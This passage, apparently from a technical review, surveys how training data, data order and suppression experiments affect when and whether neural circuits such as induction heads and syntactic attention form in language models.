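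The other condition was noisy data. When Wu and colleagues scrambled between 20% and 80% of the CIFAR-100 labels, easy-first training performed best by a wide margin. But at 20% and 60% noise, the best pacing functions kept the mislabelled images out of training altogether, so the benefit came from reweighting the data rather than ordering it. In experiments on larger sets of food photographs, easy-first training also helped only when the training budget was short or the labels were noisy.

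Hacohen and Weinshall had found gains on the full CIFAR sets as well. They used different networks and searched over extra pacing settings that ordinary training doesn't have, which may explain part of the disagreement. *An Analytical Theory of Curriculum Learning in Teacher-Student Networks* (2021) suggests another reason for conflicting results, since in its solvable model either easy-first or hard-first training can look better depending on the settings. The large study measured only accuracy, which is a more basic limit for questions about mechanisms.

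### The dispute over starting small

An older dispute shows how much training settings can matter. Elman trained a simple recurrent network to predict the next word in sentences from a small artificial grammar, such as "boys who chase dogs see girls". The network reads one word at a time and feeds its internal activity back in as a memory of earlier words. To predict "see" and not "sees", it must keep the information that "boys" is plural across the clause in between.

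The network failed when it trained on the full grammar from the start. It succeeded when Elman then trained it in five stages of five epochs each, raising the share of sentences with embedded clauses from 0 to 100% in steps of 25 points. It also succeeded on the full grammar when Elman kept its memory short at first by clearing the feedback after every three or four words, then gradually lengthened the interval. Elman proposed that simple sentences teach basic distinctions, such as noun from verb and singular from plural, and that committing to these distinctions early rules out many false solutions later.

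The five-stage curriculum added many simple sentences, so it changed exposure as well as order. The limited-memory version kept the mix of sentences fixed, but its first stage took 12 epochs.

Rohde and Plaut (1997), in *Simple Recurrent Networks and Natural Language*, tried to reproduce the result and found the opposite. They trained all networks for 26 epochs, ending on the same text, in which 75% of sentences had embedded clauses. One group trained on this text throughout, while the other spent the first 15 epochs on simpler text. Across six versions of the grammar, with 20 networks per condition, starting small never gave a lower error. It particularly hindered learning on the grammar closest to Elman's, where networks that started on the full text cut their error from about 2.6 to 0.024.

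The two sets of experiments differed in several ways:

| | 1993 experiments | 1997 experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | within ±0.001 | within ±1.0 |
| Learning rate | 0.1, then 0.06 | 0.004, then 0.0003 |
| Momentum (memory of past gradients) | none | 0.9 |
| Error measure | squared error | divergence between probabilities |
| Epochs on the final text | 5 | 11 |
| Limits on which nouns go with which verbs | none | none to strict |

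The limits in the last row matter because they make the words in a clause informative about the noun before it. If only people can walk a dog, "who walks the dog" is a hint that the noun was a person. These hints help a network carry information across a clause, and the advantage of starting with the full text grew as more clauses obeyed the limits.

Rohde and Plaut then reran the simplest grammar with settings like Elman's. Starting with the full text still gave a lower squared error than staged input, 0.088 against 0.107. But both errors were more than 20 times the 0.0042 they had reached with their own settings. Elman's failure with the full text was therefore probably due more to the training settings than to the order of the sentences. The evidence is not conclusive, because the rerun also did not reproduce Elman's success with staged input, and Elman reported that both results held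 up under several learning rates and ranges of initial weights.

Rohde and Plaut also averaged only the best 16 of the 20 networks in each condition. Leaving out the worst fifth could hide some failures, which matters because the original claim was that networks fail on the full grammar. They did find that starting small helped in one case. It reduced the error from 0.105 to 0.064 when every sentence had an embedded clause and nothing in that clause depended on the main clause. They developed their argument in a longer article, *Language acquisition in the absence of explicit negative evidence* (1999).

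The dispute is about whether a network learns the grammar at all. Elman compared internal activity and found it much better organised in a network that had learned the grammar than in one that had not. Because only one of those networks succeeded, the comparison cannot show whether two training orders that both teach the grammar lead to different mechanisms.

### Comparing one shuffle with another

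A difference between a curriculum run and a shuffled run counts as an effect of the curriculum only if it is larger than the usual difference between two shuffled runs with the same initial weights.

The usual difference between runs is not small. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) measured it in language models with 300 million parameters, using five runs for each comparison. The standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0072 when only data order varied, 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied, and 0.0082 when both did. Varying either one alone therefore produced most of the variation seen when both varied, though five runs are too few to tell which matters more.

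Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, used many more runs to separate the effects of data order and initial weights. They fine-tuned BERT, an earlier language model, 2,100 times on four tasks, pairing every data order with every set of initial weights for the final layer. On a paraphrase-recognition task, the standard deviation of scores averaged 0.058 across data orders with the initial weights fixed, and 0.059 across initial weights with the order fixed. On some tasks, some runs learned the task while others did no better than always guessing the most common answer. The scores on those tasks formed two clusters, and an average over all the runs would not represent either one.

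Some studies accidentally leave data order out of their reported variation. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), the seed changed the initial weights but not the shuffling, so all three runs in each group trained on the same batches in the same order. Their spread does not measure how much another shuffle would have changed the result.

Models with similar loss or accuracy can also behave differently. Van der Wal and colleagues found that models of the same size usually reached similar accuracy across seeds but agreed only moderately on individual answers, scoring about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two of their ten largest models had sudden jumps in loss during training and ended with unusually low accuracy. With only one run per condition, researchers could easily mistake such a result for the effect of a curriculum. Each seed changed both data order and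 initial weights, so the results can't show how much order contributed.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) measure the effect of order less directly in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They gave one model a preference for an animal, then trained a second model on number sequences that the first had written. The second model often picked up the preference, most strongly when the two started as copies of the same pretrained model. Among runs with a clear transfer, the median rise in the probability of naming the animal was 35.3 percentage points for copies, 6.0 for models that shared initial weights but not data order, and 1.9 for models that shared data order but not initial weights. Reshuffling the data thus seems to change a model enough to block most of the transfer, although the groups contained different numbers and mixtures of runs.

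The clearest evidence that reshuffling the data can change more than learning speed comes from the city experiments. Yang and Park took the initial weights and data orders of ten runs and trained a network on every combination. All the networks saw the same corpus for 12 epochs, so total exposure was equal. Of the 90 new combinations, 14 scored above the range that networks with no shared map of the two regions could reach. But no order was reliably good. The order from the best original run averaged only 0.18 with other initial weights, and that run's initial weights averaged 0.15 with other orders. Across all ten runs, the original score barely predicted how well a run's order or initial weights would do in new combinations. Some of this variation may be noise, since each combination was run only once. Still, a curriculum that works with one set of initial weights may fail with another,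 so a fair test repeats it over many initial weights and compares it with several shuffles for each.

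## Can data change when induction heads form?

Induction heads form suddenly, so their timing is easy to measure. In the language models Olsson and colleagues studied, the benefit of extra context rose steeply as the heads formed, between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and then stayed roughly constant. Later experiments tested whether changing the training data could move or stop this transition.

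### Why the heads form abruptly

An induction circuit lowers the loss only when the previous-token head, the matching and the copying all work, so each part gets only a weak gradient early in training.

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, illustrate this with a toy model. Three vectors, $a$, $b$ and $c$, must together reproduce a target, with the loss

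$$L = \tfrac12 \sum_{i,j,k} \left(a_i^* b_j^* c_k^* - a_i b_j c_k\right)^2$$

where the stars mark the target values. The gradient for each vector contains the other two as factors. Suppose each vector is a single number with a target of 1, and all three start at 0.1. The push on $a$ is then about 0.01, but it would be 0.9 if $b$ and $c$ had already reached 1. So the loss stays on a plateau while all three numbers creep upwards, then drops quickly. Holding $b$ and $c$ at their targets removes the plateau, and the loss falls along a smooth exponential curve.

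Singh and colleagues applied the same idea to a real circuit with a method they call clamping. Throughout training, they hold chosen activations at the values a finished circuit would produce and let the rest of the network learn. Unlike ablation, which identifies the parts a finished network relies on, clamping shows how one unfinished part slows the learning of the others.

They trained a two-layer, attention-only transformer on the character task, with two labelled examples and a query in each sequence. They assigned the labels at random in every sequence, so the network could solve the task only by copying from the context. Accuracy stalled at 50% because the network had learned to pick one of the two labels in the context, but not how to tell which was correct. Accuracy later jumped to 99.99%. The table shows the effect of clamping parts of a version with a single induction head.

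| Clamped | Left to learn | Training curve |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Whole circuit | Plateau, then a transition of about 200,000 steps |
| Previous-token head | Matching and label copying | Sharper transition, about 75,000 steps |
| Label copying | Previous-token head and matching | Short plateau, then about 50,000 steps |
| Previous-token head and label copying | Matching | Close to a smooth exponential |
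| Previous-token head and matching | Label copying | Smooth exponential |

The transition seems to be abrupt because three subcircuits must develop together: the previous-token head, one that matches queries to keys, and one that copies the label to the output. Earlier explanations focused on the first two.

Different properties of the data slow the learning of different subcircuits. Singh and colleagues found that raising the number of character classes above 50 made matching take longer to learn, but not copying. Raising the number of labels above 5 made copying take much longer, but not matching. Either change delayed the whole circuit, but by making the task harder rather than by rescheduling the same examples.

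### Which texts build the heads

Natural text has no setting for the number of classes or labels. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, instead searched the training data of real language models for the samples that do most to build an induction head. They used four models from the open Pythia family, with 14 to 160 million parameters, and scored each sample as follows:

1. They fed the model random sequences that repeat and measured how much a chosen induction head directly raises the score of the correct next token. Call this quantity $f$.
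2. They computed $\nabla f$, the direction in which a change to the head's weights would raise $f$ fastest.
3. For each training sample $z$, they estimated how those weights would shift if the sample counted slightly more in the loss, and how far the shift points along $\nabla f$.

The resulting influence score is

$$I(z) = -\nabla f^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla L(z)$$

where $L(z)$ is the loss on the sample and $H$ is an approximate Hessian of the training loss. The calculation covers only the head's own weights. A positive score predicts that training on the sample will strengthen the head.

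Because the score is only a prediction, Chen and colleagues tested it by retraining the models. In some runs they blocked the gradients of the highest-scoring 10% or so of samples from the period when the heads form, which delayed or suppressed the heads. In other runs they inserted second copies of the high-scoring samples, and the heads formed sooner. Blocking random samples had a negligible effect, and inserting random ones did not bring the same speed-up.

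The texts with high influence scores were very repetitive. They included XML files, LaTeX source, program code, database rows and meaningless strings such as "AczgAczgAczg". Repetition doesn't fully explain their effect, though. Chen and colleagues also inserted samples with the same repeated two- and three-token sequences, matched for properties such as subject area, and these had a weaker effect than the high-scoring samples.

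The runs with deleted samples and those with duplicated samples eventually reached similar induction scores, which makes this study the clearest example of data changing how quickly induction heads form. The influential samples' position in the corpus made little difference. In the 14-million-parameter model, Chen and colleagues replaced the ones used in steps 1,400–1,500 with high-scoring samples from earlier or later in training, and all the replacements worked better than random samples.

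The evidence covers only a short, early part of training. The intervention windows ended between steps 800 and 2,000, while a full Pythia run lasts 143,000 steps. Similar scores can also come from different heads. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head's induction score fell by 0.26 after an intervention while other heads grew stronger.

The set of heads that do induction can change during training without any intervention. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) followed three language models with about a billion active parameters each and compared the induction heads present when the circuit formed with those present at the end of training. Of all the heads in either group, only about a third were in both. To show that a curriculum changed which heads do induction, researchers would therefore need to rule out this ordinary turnover.

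### Making repeated tokens count more or less

Wang and Murfet (2026) made a larger change to the training signal in *Patterning*. They used a two-layer transformer with eight attention heads per layer and 3 million parameters. They scored every token by how strongly it engages the induction circuit. To do this they used susceptibilities, which measure how a model's components respond to changes in the data and are explained in a later section. Tokens such as the later occurrences of a rare biological term had the strongest scores. Wang and Murfet then gave these tokens a weight of 0, 1, 2 or 4 in the loss. Tokens that did not engage the circuit kept a weight of 1, and those in between got intermediate weights. They trained four models at each setting.

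With a weight of 0, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. With weights of 2 and 4, they formed earlier and had higher prefix-matching scores. The ordinary models usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while those trained with a weight of 4 often had three.

The extra heads may not implement a new mechanism. In Singh and colleagues' full network, several heads learned induction. The strongest could reach 98% accuracy alone, and the others together could do as well without it. Training with only one induction head also worked, but took longer. The third head in Wang and Murfet's models may likewise be redundant, and counting heads without ablating them cannot show whether it is.

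The weight-0 models did not learn an equally good alternative to induction. Wang and Murfet compared one model from each setting on ordinary text, and the weight-0 model had the highest loss. All the models trained for around 20,000 steps, well past the point when induction heads usually form, reusing about 4,000 steps' worth of data. A slight delay therefore probably doesn't explain the missing heads. However, Wang and Murfet did not repeat the experiment on an equal number of random tokens, the control that Şahin and colleagues used.

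### Why a weaker signal delays and a missing one prevents

Chen and colleagues' deletions left most of the useful signal in place. The top 10% of samples accounted for at most about half of the total positive influence, and the rest continued to push the heads in the same direction. The induction score rose even when the researchers blocked a random 95% of the samples, but the remaining 5% had the same mixture of repetitive and ordinary text. Wang and Murfet's weight of 0, by contrast, selectively removed the signal from the tokens that copying would have predicted.

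The toy model shows why these interventions can have such different results. Suppose its three numbers are equal, with a common size $a$ that starts at 0.1, and let $w$ be the weight on the examples that reward copying. Add a small pull towards zero, which stands for weight decay and anything else that works against the circuit:

$$\frac{da}{dt} = w\,a^2(1-a^3) - 0.02\,a$$

The strength of the whole circuit is $a^3$.

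| Weight $w$ | Time to half strength | Final strength |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.98 |
| 0.9 | 12 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 24 | 0.96 |
| 0.25 | 78 | 0.92 |
| 0.2 or less | never | 0 |

Halving the signal more than doubles the waiting time but barely changes the final circuit. With a signal of 0.2 or below, the pull towards zero is initially stronger than the push from the data, so the circuit fades before its parts can reinforce one another. The exact threshold depends on the invented numbers, but near it a small cut in the signal can turn a long delay into a complete failure. The last two rows of the table would look the same in an experiment that stopped at time 50.

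### How much repetition is enough?

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found a boundary of this kind in training data. They generated text from the word-pair statistics of a web corpus and controlled two properties of its bigrams (pairs of neighbouring tokens). Frequency, $P_A$, is the share of tokens that repeat an earlier token A in the same context. Reliability, $P_B$, is the chance that the repeated A is again followed by the same token B. Across 60 small transformers, one for each combination, a fitted curve separated those that formed induction heads from those that did not:

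$$P_B = 0.156 \times P_A^{-0.378}$$

For induction heads to form, copying has to be right about 37% of the time if 10% of tokens are repeats, and about 89% of the time if only 1% are.

Reliability mattered more than frequency. Text with a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.9 contains as many repeated bigrams as text with the values swapped, but only the first produced induction heads. In the second, copying would nearly always give the wrong token. Some dependence between neighbouring tokens also seemed necessary. When each token was independent of the one before it, apart from the imposed repeats, the prefix-matching score showed no induction heads even with both values at 0.9, although other measures showed partial copying.

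Aoyama and colleagues varied the share of natural-text passages that contained a repeated bigram. When more passages contained one, induction heads strengthened faster once they had started to form. They also tended to start forming earlier, but this trend was weak enough to be chance. No heads formed when only 30% of passages contained a repeat. Chen and colleagues found a clearer change in timing, perhaps because they selected samples for their effect on the heads and not just for containing a repeat.

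Training settings also affected the timing, regardless of model size. For a batch of $B$ sequences of $C$ tokens each, the heads started to form after about

$$U = \frac{574{,}000}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

steps. With 1,024-token sequences, the formula gives about 2,800 steps for a batch of 16 and 1,300 for a batch of 128. The larger batch needs fewer steps but almost four times as many tokens, about 170 million instead of 46 million. A claim that heads formed "earlier" therefore depends on whether the study counts steps or tokens.

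The fit covered models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters and may not hold below that range. For Pythia's batches, it puts the start of the transition near step 390, but Chen and colleagues' 14-million-parameter model went through its transition between steps 1,200 and 2,000.

As Aoyama and colleagues raised the batch size, induction heads formed in fewer steps, but the final loss first fell and then rose, so earlier formation did not always mean a better model. They leave open whether models whose heads form earlier reach the same solution as those whose heads form later.

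### Repeating whole documents

Repetition within a passage encourages a network to copy from the context, but repeating the same document many times during training can discourage copying, because the network can learn to predict the document from memory. *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (Hernandez, Brown and colleagues, 2022) studied this by training language models on 100 billion tokens, most of them seen only once and the rest drawn from a small repeated set.

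Repeating data a moderate number of times hurt performance more than repeating it only a few times or very many times. An 800-million-parameter model that saw the same 0.1% of the data about 100 times, so that repeats made up 10% of its training tokens, did nearly as badly as a model less than half its size. Hernandez and colleagues suspect that with a moderate number of repeats, the repeated set is small enough to memorise but large enough that memorising it takes up much of the network's capacity.

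Repeated data harmed copying more than it harmed general prediction. Models trained with 3% repeated tokens, at the most harmful number of repeats, had an overall test loss no worse than that of a model 15% smaller. On a test that repeated one paragraph 11 times, some of these models did only as well as a model a third of their size. On average, the models' prefix-matching scores matched those of models 32% smaller, so the induction heads themselves were weaker.

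These final measurements can't show whether the heads were permanently damaged or only delayed. With heavy repetition, test loss rose in the middle of training and later fell again, so some of the harm may have been temporary. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) also found the greatest harm at an intermediate number of repeats. In the worst case for its 344-million-parameter model, spending 10% of the computation on repeats led to a final loss no better than that of a run without repeats that used 67% of the computation. This result is about loss and doesn't show how repetition affected induction heads.

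### Speed effects, failures and the missing test of order

In the table, a failure means that the circuit did not form within the training budget.

| Change to the data | Result for induction |
|---|---|
| More classes or labels (Singh and colleagues) | Speed effect |
| Influential samples deleted or duplicated (Chen and colleagues) | Speed effect, within a short window |
| Repeated tokens at weight 2 or 4 (Wang and Murfet) | Speed effect, with extra heads of unknown importance |
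| Repeated tokens at weight 0 (Wang and Murfet) | Near-complete failure, with higher loss |
| Too few or too unreliable repeats (Aoyama and colleagues) | Failure |
| Documents repeated many times (Hernandez and colleagues) | Weaker heads and higher loss, perhaps partly temporary |

None of these studies shows two networks with equal loss and lastingly different mechanisms. Each comparison also changed how much of some kind of data the network learned from, so none tests order alone. A side experiment by Chen and colleagues comes closest to doing so. They inserted the same influential samples into the 14-million-parameter model's training either all at once after step 900 or spread evenly up to step 1,400. Spreading them out strengthened the induction head more at all four quantities tested, from 12,500 to 100,000 samples. With synthetic samples, spreading them out worked better for small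 quantities, and inserting them all at once worked better for large ones. The researchers ran each setting only once and took measurements only while the heads were forming, so the results can't show whether the order of the samples changed the final circuit.

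## What is lost when an early structure is suppressed?

When Wang and Murfet trained with a loss that excluded the tokens that reward copying, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. Suppressing a structure in this way can also show what else a network fails to learn without it. Unlike ablation, which tests whether a finished network uses a structure, suppression during training tests whether the network needed that structure in order to learn.

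Suppressing a structure during training can have different effects from ablating it in the finished network. A structure may help a network learn a skill and then fall out of use, in which case ablating it at the end does no harm. A finished network may also depend on a structure that it could have learned to do without. Its other components developed alongside that structure, so suddenly removing it can disrupt computations that would have developed differently if the structure had been suppressed during training.

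The effect of a network's internal activity can reverse during training. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) studied sentences such as "When Anna and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a ball to", which a language model should complete with the name that has appeared only once. At step 2,000 of training, the 160-million-parameter Pythia model preferred the correct name on only 32% of prompts. Some attention heads were already copying the repeated name to the output, while the head that later does most to counteract them was barely active. Disrupting the model's activity at the second "Tom" improved its answers at step 2,000 but made them much worse in the finished model, so ablating only the finished model would miss the earlier stage. Dahiya and Blondin could not explain why copying came first, and they note that finding out would require changing the data or intervening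 in training.

### Side effects of suppression

A suppression experiment can mislead if it changes more than the structure it targets. For example, dropping tokens from the loss also removes whatever else the model would have learned from predicting them. A comparison run that drops random tokens controls for the amount of training signal lost, but not for its content.

The network may also learn the same function in another form. Before choosing their final method, Şahin and colleagues tried adding the heads' prefix-matching scores to the loss as a penalty. When they computed the penalty on random repeated sequences, the network still matched and copied on ordinary text. When they computed it on the training text, the scores fell, but the network could still copy random tokens because its heads had learned to attend one position away from the penalised one and read the same information there.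 In another attempt, they reset the weights of any head whose score passed 0.3, and the network formed about three times as many induction heads as usual. An experiment that suppresses a structure must therefore test whether the function is gone, as well as whether the structure's score is low.

Finally, a penalty can harm the model in ways apart from suppressing the structure, because training must optimize the weights for two objectives. This makes the results of the best-known experiment on suppressing grammatical structure harder to interpret.

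### Syntactic attention in BERT

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) studied BERT, which learns by predicting hidden words from the text on both sides. In a trained BERT, some attention heads specialise in grammatical relations. For example, one head may link verbs to their objects, and another nouns to the adjectives that describe them. The researchers call this pattern syntactic attention structure. To measure it, they chose the best head for each type of relation and counted how often its strongest link led from a word to its grammatical parent, the word it modifies or depends on.

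The structure appeared abruptly about 20,000 steps into training, at the start of a steep fall in loss that lasted until about step 30,000. Grammatical ability jumped soon afterwards. The researchers measured it with BLiMP, a collection of 67,000 sentence pairs such as "These patients do respect themselves" and the same sentence ending in "himself". The network gets a pair right if it assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence.

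This sequence recurred across three seeds, but it doesn't prove that the grammar depends on the attention structure. In 25 public BERT models that differed only in their seed, the strength of the structure predicted neither the loss nor the BLiMP score. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues therefore added a penalty to the loss:

$$L(x) = L_{\text{MLM}}(x) + \lambda \sum_{i}\ \sum_{x_j \in D(x_i)} \gamma(x_i, x_j)$$

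$$\gamma(x_i, x_j) = \max_{h,l}\, \alpha^{(h,l)}_{ij} + \max_{h,l}\, \alpha^{(h,l)}_{ji}$$

$L_{\text{MLM}}$ is the usual loss on the masked words, $D(x_i)$ is the set of words that depend on word $x_i$, and $\alpha^{(h,l)}_{ij}$ is the attention from word $i$ to word $j$ in head $h$ of layer $l$. A positive $\lambda$ suppresses the structure and a negative one encourages it. Because $\gamma$ uses the largest attention weight in the whole network, the penalty applies whichever head the structure forms in.

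The researchers suppressed the structure with a penalty weighted by $\lambda = 0.001$. This weight is small, but the penalty is summed over all the related word pairs in a passage. A passage with 400 related pairs, each with a $\gamma$ of 0.9, would have a penalty of 0.36, compared with the ordinary network's final loss of about 1.55.

The penalty changed neither the texts nor their order. The table gives the results after 300,000 steps, averaged over three seeds. The last column is the average score on a set of language-understanding tasks after further training on each.

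| Treatment of the structure | Loss | BLiMP accuracy | Fine-tuned tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.55 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.17 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Suppressed throughout | 1.76 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Suppressed for 3,000 steps | 1.55 | 0.76 | 0.75 |

Suppressing the structure throughout training prevented the abrupt rise in grammatical ability and left BLiMP accuracy not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. It also raised the loss, but encouraging the structure raised the loss even more, so some of the harm probably came from forcing attention into or out of any pattern. The drop in BLiMP accuracy is more specific to suppression, since encouraging the structure did not cause one. It is also less certain, because both BLiMP averages have a standard error of 0.05, which makes the gap of 0.13 a little under two standard errors of the difference.

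It is also unclear what the penalty suppressed. Grammatically related words are often close together, and the suppressed network paid less attention to nearby words in general. Penalizing attention between random pairs of nearby words would help to show whether the effects came from losing attention to grammatical relations or to nearby words. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues accept that the crucial factor may be something closely associated with the structure they measured. However, when they shifted the onset of the structure, grammatical ability still rose after it, which supports a link between the two.

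### Brief suppression and a competing strategy

The permanently suppressed network's loss began falling steeply at around step 6,000, well before the structure would normally have appeared. For a short time, this network did better than the ordinary one. It seems to have learned to use more distant context. Its predictions improved first when it could see long stretches of text, and its attention settled on a few words that were not necessarily nearby.

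If this strategy competes with syntactic attention, briefly suppressing the structure might let the network learn both. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues tested this by removing the penalty at different points. After 3,000 steps of suppression, the structure formed sooner and more strongly than usual. At step 100,000, the network's loss was 1.75, compared with 1.77 for ordinary training. This difference was statistically significant, but the differences in BLiMP accuracy and on the fine-tuned tasks were not. The researchers chose 3,000 steps because that setting had the lowest loss at step 100,000, so the comparison is biased in its favour.

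By step 300,000 the two losses were equal and the advantage was no longer significant, so the clearest benefit of brief suppression was faster learning. The predictions of the two kinds of network still differed more than those of two ordinary networks with different seeds usually do, although their internal representations had become about as similar as an ordinary pair's. Early suppression may therefore have had a lasting effect at equal loss, but the measurements don't identify a circuit that differs.

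Suppressing the structure past step 6,000 delayed and weakened its later formation, and still longer suppression prevented it. The harm was greatest when the penalty ended while the competing strategy was still forming. Networks that had completed that transition never regained the structure but were only moderately worse. The harm therefore did not simply grow with the length of suppression. The pattern held when every network trained for exactly 50,000 steps after the penalty ended, so a shorter recovery time does not explain it.

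The result resembles a critical period, but the cause may instead be that a sudden change of objective does the most harm in the middle of a transition. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues also suggest that starting with simple data could lead a network to learn simple strategies that limit its later learning. Their experiment did not test this, because the data never changed.

### Do finished models use their syntax heads?

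The BERT experiment suggests that syntactic attention helps a network learn grammar. Timkey and Linzen (2026), in *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, tested whether a trained model still depends on this attention. They used the small version of GPT-2, in which earlier work had found that four of the 144 heads usually attend from a verb to its subject.

Timkey and Linzen used 48 test sentences that contained a subject and a distracting noun, as in "The flower by the bed is", where the next word could suit the flower ("blooming") or the bed ("made"). They forced the four heads to attend only to the distracting noun when the model reached the verb. They then scored the model's preference on a scale where 1 means that it predicts as if the flower were the only noun, and 0 as if the bed were.

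The average score fell from 0.94 to 0.72, so the model still strongly favoured the true subject. Redirecting four random heads instead had a larger effect in 12.3% of resampled comparisons, too many to rule out chance. On a second measure, which used the probabilities of all possible next words, random heads had a larger effect in only 3.5% of comparisons. The evidence that these four heads have a special role is therefore mixed.

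Other components may also carry information about the subject, which could explain the small effect. Timkey and Linzen also suggest that the heads mattered more earlier in training and are a remnant of that stage. This would fit the BERT result well, but they couldn't test it because GPT-2's intermediate checkpoints are not public. The BERT penalty also acted on every head throughout training, while the GPT-2 test redirected four heads in a different kind of model. A direct test would use the same model to suppress the structure during training and ablate it at many checkpoints.

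### Training without a reward for copying

Şahin and colleagues used reweighting instead of a penalty to suppress induction. They call their method HAPAX, after the linguists' term *hapax legomenon*, a word that occurs only once in a text. For a sequence $x_1, \dots, x_T$, the method drops from the loss every position in the set

$$\mathcal{M} = \{\, j : (x_{i-1}, x_i) = (x_{j-1}, x_j) \text{ for some } i < j \,\}$$

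In "A B C D A B", it drops the second B because the pair "A B" has already appeared. It keeps the second A because the pair "D A" is new, so an induction head could not have predicted that A.

The researchers trained a billion-parameter model on 41.7 billion tokens. The rule dropped 31.7% of the tokens from the loss without changing their order.

HAPAX removes the reward for copying and also trains the network to avoid copying. Every position left in the loss completes a new pair, so the token that an induction head would copy there is always wrong. HAPAX also averages the loss over only the remaining tokens, so each of them counts about 1.5 times as much as before.

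After 5,000 training steps, the ordinary network correctly continued repeated sequences of random tokens 93.7% of the time, and the HAPAX network 13.3%. A third network, with the same number of tokens dropped at random, scored 93.5%. The loss of copying therefore came from which tokens HAPAX dropped, rather than how many. The random-drop run stopped at step 5,000, so this comparison doesn't cover later training. At the end of the main runs, the HAPAX network's accuracy was still 66% lower than the ordinary network's. It also did worse on most tasks where the answer was in the prompt. For example, it picked the first of five listed words only 17% of the time, compared with 96% for the ordinary network.

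### Learning from examples without copying

The main question was whether this network could still learn tasks whose answers are not in the prompt, which the paper calls abstractive tasks. For example, after "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", the network should answer "Cairo". The researchers used 34 such tasks, with five examples in each prompt.

Some tasks have so few possible answers that the correct one often appears in the examples. The researchers therefore tested each task twice, the second time using only examples whose answers differed from the correct one. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

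| Tasks | Ordinary | HAPAX | Ordinary, answer excluded | HAPAX, answer excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter rules, such as capitalising (8) | 28.6 | 27.3 | 25.7 | 31.7 |
| Word forms and meanings (4) | 30.3 | 39.8 | 30.3 | 39.9 |
| Facts (11) | 18.1 | 18.8 | 12.4 | 21.4 |
| Translation into English (8) | 4.3 | 6.1 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Whole sentences and passages (3) | 39.2 | 9.4 | 4.7 | 18.1 |
| All (34) | 20.6 | 19.5 | 15.1 | 22.1 |

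On average, the HAPAX network did about as well as the ordinary one on the standard test and clearly better when the researchers excluded the correct answer from the examples. But the second comparison exaggerates its advantage, because the HAPAX network had learned to avoid copying, which helps on this kind of test. When the task is to say whether a review is positive or negative, excluding the correct answer means that all five examples show the wrong one. A network that tends to copy labels will then nearly always be wrong, and the ordinary network's accuracy on this task fell from 64.6% to 2.7%.

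Tasks whose answers rarely repeat give the fairest comparison, because excluding the answer hardly changes the prompts. On word forms and translation, the HAPAX network did better on both tests. Both networks were more accurate on most tasks with five examples than with one, so they were learning from the prompt. The ability to solve tasks with the answer excluded appeared at about the same time in both networks, so suppressing induction did not delay this kind of learning.

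A stricter version of HAPAX also dropped a token when a similar but not identical pair had appeared earlier. It removed 52.5% of tokens from the loss, and average accuracy fell to 10.9% on the standard test and 12.8% with the answer excluded. Translation still improved, to 7.9%. The researchers did not train a network with 52.5% of tokens dropped at random, so the overall decline could come from weaker copying or from losing more than half the training signal.

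The main comparison used one seed per condition. Şahin and colleagues trained two more pairs of networks on different hardware, and in each pair the ability to solve abstractive tasks again appeared at similar times. They also repeated the comparison with networks of 2.8 billion parameters. The HAPAX network scored 25.2% on the standard test and the ordinary one scored 23.0%. With the answer excluded, the HAPAX network scored 30.3% and the ordinary one 18.4%.

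### The heads that remained

In the ordinary network, 12 of the 128 attention heads reached a prefix-matching score above 0.8 at some point, most of them suddenly. In the HAPAX network only one did, and it developed gradually. The counts were similar for the extra seeds, with eight or nine such heads in the ordinary networks and one or two in the HAPAX networks.

Many of the remaining heads no longer functioned as induction heads. Six of the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores in the HAPAX network lowered the score of the token they attended to, compared with two of the top ten in the ordinary network. This is expected under a rule that makes copying always wrong.

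Some prefix matching may persist because the initial weights favour it. Şahin and colleagues took an early layer's output, which included information about previous tokens, from the partly trained ordinary network and pasted it into the same network with its initial random weights. The highest prefix-matching score in the later layers rose from 0.076 to 0.122. Several of the heads whose scores rose were among the strongest matching heads at the end of training. Previous-token information has other uses, such as joining the pieces of a word, so a network can learn to represent it without any reward for copying.

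The HAPAX network also developed function-vector heads, which carry information about the task that the examples demonstrate. Ablating these heads reduced accuracy on abstractive tasks. The two networks seem to solve tasks differently, since removing the two strongest previous-token heads brought the ordinary network's accuracy almost to zero but did much less harm to the HAPAX network. A researcher who studied only the ordinary network might overestimate how much learning from examples depends on those heads.

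This is evidence that the training data changed the mechanism the network learned, although the HAPAX and ordinary networks did not reach equal loss. At step 5,000, the loss on ordinary text was 3.76 for the HAPAX network, 2.67 for the ordinary network and 2.70 for the random-token network. The HAPAX network's loss was higher largely because it could not predict repeated text.

### Does in-context learning depend on induction heads?

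The HAPAX results seem to conflict with those of Chen, Luo and Pan, who used selected training samples to speed up or delay induction heads in small Pythia models. Adding the samples improved both the heads and the models' ICL scores, while blocking them weakened both. Chen, Luo and Pan describe this as direct causal evidence that induction heads support ICL, as Olsson and colleagues had proposed.

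The studies measured ICL differently. Chen, Luo and Pan used Wikipedia text and calculated

$$\text{ICL score} = L_{500} - \text{mean}(L_{0:50})$$

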